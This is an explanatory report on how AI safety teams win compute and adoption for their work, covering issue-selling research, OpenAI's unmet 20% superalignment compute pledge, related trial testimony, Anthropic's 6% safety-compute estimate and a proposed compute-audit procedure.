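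So evidence sometimes came before resources. A safety team that lacks compute can run a small demonstration with what it has and use the result to ask for more. But this favours faults that can be shown in a screenshot. Most of the interviewees also said they had no measures of their work's real effect, which made it harder to get credit.

Rakova and colleagues found their interviewees through personal recommendations, and most worked in the United States. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and dealt largely with fairness and accountability. Companies such as OpenAI now pay people to work on safety, so volunteers do less of the work there, but prevention is still about as hard to measure.

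The researchers also presented early findings at a workshop, which recommended giving veto power to people at different levels of an organisation. A veto would reduce the need for issue selling, because its holder can stop a release without persuading anyone. But it would not provide any compute, and leaders who resent its use can cut the holder's budget.

Nanda's account is closer to the position of an AI safety team today. He now thinks he was badly wrong to assume that if an idea would make a company money, somebody was already doing it, and that if it wouldn't, nobody would allow it. A company of more than about 1,000 people has many decision-makers, each protecting something different, and nobody whose sole job is to look for gaps. No one objects to many useful safety measures, but they happen late or not at all unless a safety team makes them happen.

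He listed four things that decision-makers consider before they put a safety technique into a leading model:

1. Whether it solves a problem that they care about.
2. What side effects it has, including damage to the model's performance.
3. How much it adds to the cost of running the model.
4. How much work it takes to build into the existing system.

Academic papers often neglect the side effects of the solutions they propose. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attempts at cybercrime, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Even if the monitor catches every attempt, it will also flag about a million harmless requests, or 1,000 for each real attempt. A product head would be right to refuse such a monitor, even if she took the danger seriously.

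An idea that needs almost no compute to run can still fail because it takes too much work to build in. Nanda's example was a technique for strengthening a concept inside the model, such as "be ethical". It needs very little extra computation, but engineers would have to change highly optimised code that many other teams share, and each team would have to check that nothing had broken. A separate program that only reads the model's output meets less resistance. He also recommends writing the code before proposing the change, so that busy engineers only have to accept it.

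His advice on emails to strangers also works for memos. He assumes that the reader is busy and may stop at any point, so he advises putting the request first, in a short paragraph, with a link to a longer document. This format would suit a head of research who is ranking 300 projects.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI, gave a similar account to Rob Wiblin in December 2025. A model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, from speaking many languages to running fast, and a change made for safety can unexpectedly upset others. The company can therefore make only a few such changes at a time. Shah said that the company does care about safety, but that people who want something from it would do better to treat it as apathetic than as hostile, and to explain exactly what it should do and why that won't harm anything else.

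Shah also said that his team has plenty of ideas, and that implementing them is the harder part. He increasingly needs people who will build the obvious thing and get it into the product, which takes more software engineering. A safety team with this problem would gain little from extra chips alone, so its request should include engineers' time.

Nanda and Shah work for the same company, and neither said how many of his team's proposals had failed. Nanda also presented his remarks as lessons about large organisations in general. But unlike the hospital managers and the MBA students, both have had to persuade other teams to accept safety techniques.

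### How one success helps the next

Most of this research treats each attempt to sell an issue separately. Howard-Grenville (2007), in *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time*, instead followed one group at a high-tech manufacturer for six years. The group wanted engineers to consider the environment when designing new manufacturing processes. Howard-Grenville used observation and documents as well as interviews, so her account depends less on what sellers remembered.

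The group's moves changed markedly over the period because it gradually acquired assets and adjusted its approach in response to earlier results. Howard-Grenville calls this "resourcing". In her model, a move works when it fits the ideas that recipients already use to make sense of their work, and sellers get better at finding that fit with practice. A study of one company can't show how common the pattern is, but it suggests that a new safety team should not judge its methods by its first few refusals.

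Nanda described something similar at AI companies. He looks for common ground between what colleagues want now and the techniques he thinks will matter for much more capable systems. Colleagues who want a monitor for ordinary misuse will help get it adopted, even if they have no interest in his longer-term reasons. Once it is running, the company has the code, some data on how well it works and a precedent. It is then easier for the safety team to ask for a small addition to a system everyone knows than to ask for a new one.

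For compute, the equivalent asset is a record of how the team used its last allocation. If the coding team's pilot finishes on time and changes a decision, the head of research has a reason to believe the team's next estimate. Before each request, the team could also write down whom it will approach, what it expects and why, then compare this with what happened. After a dozen requests, these notes would be better evidence about its own company than the hospital managers' recollections.

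Small, useful projects can also draw a team away from the risks that worry it most. Nanda judges work by whether it advances safety more than it advances the model's general abilities. By that test, work that helps the product can be worth doing, but not for that reason alone.

### Separate safety teams and staff inside product teams

Where a company puts its safety staff determines which leaders they see in an ordinary week and affects which budget they can draw on. In some companies, as at OpenAI in 2025, top executives first split compute between research and products. A safety researcher in a product team there might persuade the head of product to give her chips that the heads of research do not control.

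| Arrangement | Leaders it meets most often | Compute within easiest reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety team | Heads of research | Research budget | Product teams may ignore its findings |
| Safety staff in a product team | Head of product | Product budget | Their manager also wants to launch on time |
| Applied safety team working with product teams | Both, though less often | Depends on who agrees to pay | Urgent product faults can take over its work |

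Product teams at Facebook were free not to use the company's bias tool, which shows the weakness of a separate team. Staff who work beside the engineers learn about planned changes early and can propose a safeguard while it is still easy to add. They also learn about the constraints that Shah described. But their pay and promotion depend on a manager who has a launch date to meet, and they may have no colleague who shares their concerns. The members of Meta's Responsible AI team who moved to generative AI may have worked more closely with the people building the models, but they no longer had a team of their own.

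Research on corporate privacy suggests using both arrangements. Rakova and colleagues cite Bamberger and Mulligan, who recommended getting privacy onto the board's agenda, appointing a specialist who works across departments, and building expertise inside business units. The specialist can win attention and resources from senior leaders, while people in the units change everyday practice. However, privacy staff usually had a law to support their case, which made it easier for them to get leaders' attention.

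Google DeepMind has tried something in between. By September 2025 Nanda's group had started an applied interpretability team, run by Arthur Conmy, to develop techniques for use in the models customers receive. Nanda came to appreciate the four tests through this work. If his researchers had only continued publishing, they might not have learned why a good technique might never be adopted.

None of this evidence compares the arrangements directly, so a company has to choose based on what it wants the staff to do. In the coding case, someone in the product team is best placed to get the checking program built, because she can show the head of product the false reports and write the code herself. She would struggle to get 12 training runs whose results may help only a later model, so that request should come from a separate team with access to the chief scientist. She also needs a way to reach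 that team's leader in case the head of product overrules her on something serious, and it would be wise to agree on one in advance.

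## The dispute over OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI promised its superalignment team compute in 2023 and, by most accounts, delivered only a small part of it. The team began with advantages that few issue sellers have: a co-founder of the company led it, the chief executive had argued for creating it, and OpenAI had announced its budget publicly. The case is therefore a test of how much good selling can achieve.

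### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's goal was to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team.

They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". First they needed a way to train such a system on tasks that people find hard to judge. They also needed automated ways to search it for bad behaviour, and they needed to test the whole process on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

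The idea of an in-house team came at least partly from the buyer, Sam Altman. In the spring of 2023 he stopped talking about endowing a prize and argued for a superalignment team instead, according to the New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

OpenAI stated the promise twice in the announcement, in different words. Near the top, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main research bet but added that it expected many teams to contribute. Someone who read only the first statement would probably conclude that the new team was getting the 20%, but the second would also allow other teams to use some of it.

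OpenAI also wrote that the team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. So the company promised the 20% to superintelligence alignment, which it treated as separate from its ordinary safety work.

The announcement lists Leike and Sutskever, the issue's sellers, as its authors, but it gives no schedule for providing the compute and no method of counting it. It is not publicly known whether they could have insisted on clearer terms. Leike was pleased at the time. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Farrow and Marantz later estimated that the promised compute could have been worth more than a billion dollars.

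### Refused requests and the board crisis

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, that the team received far less than 20% and got its compute through the ordinary budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. OpenAI did not reserve a fifth of its chips for the team.

Kahn relied on about six people familiar with the team's work, who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it.

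All the sources said the team never got close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leaders also routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The team still did some of its research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

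By then the team had also lost the daily help of Sutskever, its most senior member. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Employees rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he formally remained an employee until May 2024. According to some reports, he was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this. They said nobody else on the team had enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

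### The resignations and the end of the team

In mid-May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI and said he was confident it would build advanced AI that was safe and beneficial. Leike posted "I resigned" on May 15 and explained why two days later. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. But he had disagreed with its leaders about "core priorities for quite some time", as quoted in Goldman and Kahn's (2024) *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

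Leike also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. He gave no figures and did not mention the 20%, but he made the complaint publicly, under his own name, and he knew what the team had asked for.

On the day of Leike's explanation, OpenAI confirmed that the team, which had lasted ten months, would no longer exist as a separate unit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported that the company was integrating the team's members more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals. About 25 people remained. Gizmodo (2024), citing Wired, reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models.

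Other safety staff left too. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as a person) remained. He told Fortune (2024) that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

### The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2%

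Fortune's sources gave only an upper limit for the team's compute, but Farrow and Marantz reported an estimate in April 2026. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes. Tech Brew reported the same range. One of the team's researchers said most of this compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

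Older chips do fewer calculations in an hour, so if the four people were counting chips, the team's share of the company's processing capacity was probably below 1% to 2%. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

The New Yorker's figure seems to support Fortune's report, but the two may not be independent, because the team was so small that some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. The figure is also a share of the company's compute, whereas OpenAI had promised 20% of what it held in July 2023, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

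Farrow and Marantz also reported that when Leike complained to Murati about the missing compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Mowshowitz's conclusion that the superalignment programme was "always fake" goes too far, because a leader can make a promise sincerely and later find it too expensive. But if Murati did say this, at least one senior executive had stopped treating the 20% as something OpenAI owed.

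### How OpenAI answered

Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike in May 2024. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising the level of its safety work as its models became more powerful. They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe. The parts of the reply he quotes do not mention the 20%.

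Two months later, in a letter dated July 22, 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked what steps it was taking if it did, and what percentage it was spending if it did not.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on July 31 that the company would uphold the commitment, NDTV reported. He wrote that it had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman said much the same in a post the next day. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI did not have to give one.

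The wording had changed since the announcement:

| Date | Statement | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 5, 2023 | Announcement | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| July 31, 2024 | Kwon's letter | Compute secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company | Several years |
| August 1, 2024 | Altman's post | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

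OpenAI had a fair point about the team, since it had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had also broadened the purpose to "safety efforts", which can include the filters and misuse checks that protect ChatGPT today. OpenAI had listed those as separate work in 2023. With the broader purpose, the company could reach 20% without giving the superalignment researchers any more compute.

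OpenAI's decision to move the researchers into its wider research group is easier to defend. Several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the team apart might have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can set safety staff and other researchers against each other. The experience of Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind also suggests that safety researchers get more of their work adopted when they work closely with the people who build the models.

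However, OpenAI made the change just as both of the team's leaders left, so it looks more like a response to their departure than a considered plan. The Information also noted that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power. He was one of four directors on a new Safety and Security Committee, which would advise the board. The change also made compute harder to track. A researcher in a larger group may gain access to that group's chips, but outsiders could no longer ask about the superalignment team's share because the team no longer existed.

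### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

In 2024 Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Brockman. He claimed they had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and two witnesses testified about OpenAI's safety teams.

Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell to testify. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, and she was concerned that the directors who joined after the November 2023 crisis had less safety experience than those they replaced.

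Campbell left after OpenAI told her it would dissolve her team. She said it would be difficult to achieve the company's mission "without that kind of work being done". The newspaper dates the end of both her team and the superalignment team to late 2024, but reports from May 2024 show that the superalignment team had already closed.

Under cross-examination, Campbell was asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, like the compute OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Safety teams compete with products for chips, but product sales and the investors that products attract also pay for most of those chips. A purely charitable OpenAI might have given its alignment researchers a much larger share of its chips but had far fewer chips overall.

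OpenAI called Zico Kolter, the board member who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, to testify. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he said, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. He said about 200 people worked on safety at the company. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Kolter also said other teams were doing some of the research that the superalignment and AGI Readiness teams had done.

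Kolter joined the board in August 2024, three months after the superalignment team closed, so he did not witness the refusals as a director. The 200 people he counts include staff who work on guardrails, write rules for how models should behave or investigate misuse. Kokotajlo was counting a much narrower group when he put the total at about 30. Kolter's evidence shows that a safety body at OpenAI can delay a release, which is a considerable power, but this does not necessarily give it any say over a research team's chips. One of OpenAI's sharpest critics told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's group, particularly if it could hire staff.

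OpenAI won the case on May 18, 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits of his claims, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Musk said he would appeal.

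So the court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether Campbell or Kolter had described it more accurately, and it did not rule on the 20% promise. Musk's claims concerned breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the judge had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

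### How good the evidence is

The best-documented facts concern what OpenAI promised. Most of the evidence about what it delivered is anonymous.

| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to superintelligence alignment | Documented | The 2023 announcement |
| OpenAI later said that the promise covered safety across the company | Documented | Kwon's letter and Altman's post |
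| The team sometimes struggled for compute in early 2024 | Public and named, not sworn | Leike |
| Leaders routinely refused flex requests | Anonymous | Kahn's sources |
| The team got 1% to 2% of the company's compute | Anonymous | Four people who spoke to The New Yorker |
| Most of it was on the oldest cluster | Anonymous | One researcher on the team |
| Murati called the commitment unrealistic | Reported; the source is not named | The New Yorker |
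| OpenAI shifted from research towards products | Sworn | Campbell |
| About 200 people work on safety, and the committee twice asked for a delay | Sworn | Kolter |

The anonymous accounts agree with one another and with Leike's public complaint, and OpenAI has not responded with its own figure, so the team probably got far less compute than it expected. But it is much harder to say why leaders refused, because none of the accounts includes a budget, a copy of a refused request, or a record of what other teams asked for and received.

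### Was the promise too vague?

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether the company would spread the compute evenly over the four years or provide most of it at the end. If most of it was due at the end, OpenAI had not broken its promise when it closed the team, and would still have until July 2027 to provide the compute.

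The vague wording let OpenAI refuse individual requests without openly breaking its word, but it doesn't explain why leaders wanted to refuse them. If the problem had been a misunderstanding about how to count the compute, McGrew or Murati could have shown the team a schedule with more compute in later years. None of the accounts mentions such a schedule, and Murati reportedly told Leike that the commitment was unrealistic, not that he had misread it.

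Closing the team also makes it harder to believe the most generous reading of the promise, that OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. OpenAI would have needed researchers ready to use it. The company could have planned to give the compute to others, but it has not described such a plan publicly.

### Did the team lose its sponsor?

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after the November 2023 crisis. Issue-selling research would lead us to expect this when a project loses its champion.

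The superalignment team may have been in a worse position than a team whose sponsor takes another job, because its sponsor, Sutskever, had voted to fire the chief executive. Leaders who had just survived that vote might have been wary of anything associated with him. But no published account shows that they punished the team for it, and the timing alone cannot prove that they did.

Another of Kahn's sources disagreed with the rest and said the compute problems had existed from the start, before Sutskever turned against Altman. If that is right, losing Sutskever cannot be the main explanation, because the team was already failing to get its compute when he, its co-leader, was also a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board.

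The two accounts can be reconciled. The five sources said the problems worsened, so some could have existed earlier. Leike's remark that his team had struggled "over the past few months" fits a decline in early 2024, but he wasn't describing the team's first months. Most likely, the team got too little compute from the start and then found it even harder to get more.

The early period also lasted only about four months, from the announcement to the crisis, so the team probably went through just one or two quarterly budgets with Sutskever's support. It was still hiring, and a new team may not be able to use a large allocation immediately. A low early budget is therefore weaker evidence of leaders' intentions than the refusals that continued into 2024. It would help to know whether leaders refused any flex requests before November and how large those requests were, but Kahn's article doesn't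 date individual refusals.

### Were there too few chips for everyone?

OpenAI's leaders thought chips were scarce. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman envisaged a chip venture with $5 trillion to $7 trillion of investment, and Brockman later described the company's process for dividing compute as painful. Such a company could have refused many of a team's requests even if its leaders thought highly of the team's work.

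But the promise applied to compute that OpenAI had already secured. When the company promised the 20% in July 2023, it knew that its products and other research projects would need the same chips. A shortage could excuse OpenAI if "secured" included chips that suppliers had agreed to deliver but delivered late. OpenAI has not publicly given this explanation.

A shortage also forces leaders to choose between teams, but it does little to explain why the superalignment team got so little compute. The shortage would account for much of what Kahn's sources described if leaders refused most teams' flex requests in 2024, but not if they mainly refused this team's. Other teams' refusal rates are not public. The researcher's statement about old chips suggests that the team was a low priority, but other research teams may have been using the same cluster.

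### Did leaders want something else?

Leike's own explanation was that he and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about the company's core priorities. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) made the fullest case for this view a few days after the team closed. Salib, a law professor, argued that Leike and Sutskever were talented enough engineers that they could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable. He also argued that people who believed AI could be catastrophic would leave one of the best places to prevent a catastrophe only if they thought the company had given up on safety.

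The argument works better for Leike than for Sutskever. Sutskever had reason enough to leave after he tried and failed to remove his chief executive, and he said publicly that he still trusted OpenAI to build safe AI. Salib also considers whether OpenAI had reasonably changed its mind about how dangerous AGI was, but replies that closing the team within a year would still have been irresponsible.

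He says less about a disagreement over method. Altman and Brockman's reply suggests that they thought the company would learn more from testing each new model than from research on systems that did not yet exist. Leaders who believed this could refuse the superalignment team's requests and still sincerely support other safety work.

If leaders had come to prefer testing current models, the teams that did this work should have gained compute while the superalignment team went without. Those teams would have struggled too if leaders had simply put products ahead of safety. Kwon's letter is consistent with the first explanation, which is more favourable to OpenAI, but the company did not release the breakdown of compute by team that would confirm it. The OpenAI employee known as roon has since said that the current alignment team has plenty of compute, but also gave no figures.

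Campbell's sworn evidence that OpenAI moved towards products supports the less favourable version. Kolter's evidence supports the more favourable one, but only for the period after August 2024. Murati's reported remark is consistent with both. In both versions, leaders ranked the superalignment team's work below other uses of the chips.

That ranking is probably the main cause of the shortfall. It explains both the low budgets from the start, which the dissenting source described, and the refusals that continued after the crisis. The team then lost Sutskever, the person best able to challenge the ranking, and the promise was so vague that it gave the team little to hold leaders to. Knowing how often other teams' requests were refused could change this judgement.

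### Whether better selling could have changed the result

Issue-selling research predicts some of what went wrong. It suggests that teams should have more than one sponsor, but the superalignment team apparently had nobody to replace Sutskever. It also suggests that teams should fit their requests to what leaders already value. If Altman and Brockman wanted lessons from current models, Leike's team might have done better by asking for chips to test its methods on the next model due for release. It could have built on its December 2023 experiments, which used existing models. Whether the team made such a request is not public.

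But a different kind of request might not have helped. According to Kahn's sources, leaders routinely refused flex requests, which were for extra capacity on particular projects rather than the whole 20%. Leike also had direct access to Murati and raised the missing compute with her. If she told him to stop because the promise had never been realistic, his problem was not that leaders had failed to notice the issue.

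The superalignment team had already succeeded by most of the measures used in research on issue selling, and this is the hardest fact for that research to explain. The July 2023 announcement was a clear success by the standard that Mayer and colleagues used. The team's troubles began once leaders had agreed, which is about where most studies of issue selling end.

The announcement also gave leaders much of what they wanted before they had provided any compute. Leike later called it an effective tool for keeping staff, and it showed the public that OpenAI took the danger seriously. Delivering the compute would have added little to either benefit and would have delayed other projects. The team was therefore in its strongest position before July 5, while OpenAI still needed Leike and Sutskever to put their names to the plan. They might have used that time to ask for a schedule, a first quarterly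 allocation and a named executive responsible for delivering the compute.

After that, the strongest pressure came from outside. Leike's resignation and Kahn's article led to the senators' questions, which made OpenAI put its commitment in writing again. By then the team no longer existed, and the new wording let OpenAI count almost any safety work towards the 20%.

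## Writing and checking a compute commitment

OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered 20% of the compute the company had secured by July of that year. OpenAI's total compute kept growing, so the promised amount would have been a smaller share of it each year, even on a generous reading of the pledge.

### How 20% can become less than 1%

Suppose a company makes the same pledge when it has 100 units of compute, where a unit is a fixed amount of processing capacity running for a year. Its compute then triples annually, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The rate is illustrative, but it is close to estimated growth in spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. Capacity may grow even faster than spending, because newer chips usually do more work for the same money.

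The company could claim to have kept its promise if it gave its safety team 20 units in each of the four years. It could also claim this if it gave the team 20 units in total, either as five a year or as 1, 2, 2 and then 15, which would leave most of the compute until the end.

| Year | Fleet | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1, 2, 2 and 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
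| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The fleet supplies 4,000 units over the four years. The team gets 80 units if the pledge means 20 a year, but only 20 if it means 20 in total. Somebody who took the pledge to mean a fifth of the company's compute would have expected 800 units, 40 times as many as under the narrowest reading.

At Anthropic's faster rate of growth, 20 units would be 0.3% of the fleet by the fourth year. Growth could also slow. Epoch AI notes that if the top companies come to use a much larger part of the world's compute, their growth will depend more directly on how quickly the industry can produce it. The team's share would then keep falling, but more slowly.

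A reported share is therefore hard to interpret without its date and the total it was measured against. People close to the superalignment team described a share of 1% to 2%, which is far below 20% of the fleet but would fit the first year of the back-loaded schedule in the table.

### The terms a commitment needs

A team that is negotiating for compute can close most of these gaps by settling seven terms in writing.

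| Term | What to write down | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | A percentage of the compute the company uses in the current quarter | The share shrinks as the fleet grows |
| Period | A minimum for every quarter | Leaders leave most of the compute until the end |
| Chip generation | Processing capacity, with the same mix of old and new chips as other research | The company meets the share with its worst machines |
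| Reassignment | Who may take the compute away, and how they must record it | The team loses compute in an ordinary budget round |
| Flex compute | A right to request more on the same terms as other teams | Leaders treat the minimum as a maximum |
| Safety work | A list of what counts, fixed in advance | The company counts product filters or routine release tests |
| Reporting | A named person who gives the figures, and to whom | Leaders answer questions about the share without a number |

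A commitment can promise the safety team a percentage of research and development compute or of the whole fleet. A percentage of research and development compute is easier for a head of research to promise, because it comes from a budget they control. But if the top executives move chips from research to products, the safety team loses compute along with everyone else in research. A percentage of the whole fleet protects the team from that, but only the top executives can grant it.

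A commitment to a percentage of current compute may also give the team more than it can use as the fleet grows. In the example, 20% of the fleet rises from 20 units to 540 in three years. A team of 25 people might have no sensible use for 27 times its original compute, so a lower percentage, reviewed annually, may be better.

The chip term matters because a team's share of the chips can differ from its share of the processing capacity. Suppose a company has 500 old chips and 500 new ones, and each new chip does four times the work of an old one. A safety team that gets 100 old chips has 10% of the chips but only 4% of the capacity. Even counting capacity correctly isn't enough, since an experiment on the newest model may not run on the old machines at all, so the team should ask for access to the hardware that runs the models it wants to study.

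The rule on reassignment determines whether the compute is ring-fenced. If the head of research can grant the compute and then withdraw it the next quarter, the commitment is no different from an ordinary budget. A stronger rule would let only the chief executive withdraw the compute, with written notice to the board giving the reason. This would still allow withdrawal in an emergency.

A short commitment could cover all this: "In every quarter from January 2027 to December 2030, the alignment team will have at least 5% of our research and development compute, adjusted for chip speed and including current hardware. Only the chief executive may reduce this share, and must tell the board why. The team may request more. Compute for product filters and required release tests does not count toward it. The finance department will report the team's share to the board each quarter." A lawyer would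 want more definitions, but this version would have answered most of the questions the superalignment team was left with.

The finance department is better placed to report the compute figures than the safety team or the head of research, who both have an interest in the result. The company also needs to decide who will see the figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes measures of how far AI is taking over AI research, suggests that some metrics may be too sensitive to publish and could go only to governments or outside auditors. A company could treat its compute figures that way, but employees and outsiders would then have to trust the auditor to object if the company missed its target.

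### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic published a share of this kind on September 17, 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

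Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported that the company called this estimate conservative. Anthropic did not count work that advances both safety and capability as safety research, and it left out the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse.

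Research and development took more than half of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, safety research used between 3% and 6% of the company's total compute. But a week is a short sample. Suppose safety research uses six units of compute every week and all research normally uses 100. If a large training run adds 50 units one week, safety's share of research compute drops from 6% to 4%, even though the safety team has as much compute as before. A quarterly average would smooth out most of this variation.

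Press reports disagree about what another number from the same post, 12%, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as AI-driven work's share of all research compute. These are shares of different totals, and a reader who saw only one of the reports would have no reason to suspect a problem.

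Anthropic also cautioned that safety research often needs less compute than training a leading model, so its share of compute understates the effort that goes into it. This is reasonable because some useful safety experiments need only small models. However, a team that expects little compute will plan experiments that use little, which will make it look as if the team doesn't need more. A company could test for this by also publishing how much compute its safety researchers requested.

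Anthropic calculated the 6% figure itself. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with access to internal systems and data similar to what its own risk assessors have. It also acknowledged that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks. OpenAI has published no matching figure for its alignment work, so nobody can tell from Anthropic's number which company gives more to safety.

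### A procedure for checking the share

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how a company could regularly produce such figures and have an auditor check them. The proposal is meant to slow AI development by limiting compute for capability research, but a safety team could use the same records to check whether a company kept its compute commitment. The procedure has four steps.

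1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry includes the code and datasets. For a model answering requests, it includes which model ran and whether the results feed back into training. When an AI agent starts a job, the log links the job to the agent.
2. **Classification.** Staff convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines and new racks that had not started work.
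3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error rate, the conversion ratios between chips and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.
4. **Audit.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capability research:

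| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer traffic reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company's safety research would fall within the 4% before the change. That 4% becomes about 6%, similar to Anthropic's figure, when measured against research jobs alone, without the reused customer traffic. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so a company that wanted to look generous could report the higher one while a critic quoted the lower.

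The disclosure should also describe some of the projects the company classified as having little effect on capability. Dean and Larsen suggest about 30, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. This would catch large errors quickly. If a mislabelled project uses 5% of the compute in that category, it has a 79% chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent draws (1 − 0.95³⁰). A project using 1% has only a 26% chance of appearing in one such report, but an 84% chance over six. A reader would still have to recognise from the description that the label was wrong.

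Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry legal penalties. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large AI developers, and later move the figures into financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully to avoid signing a false report by accident.

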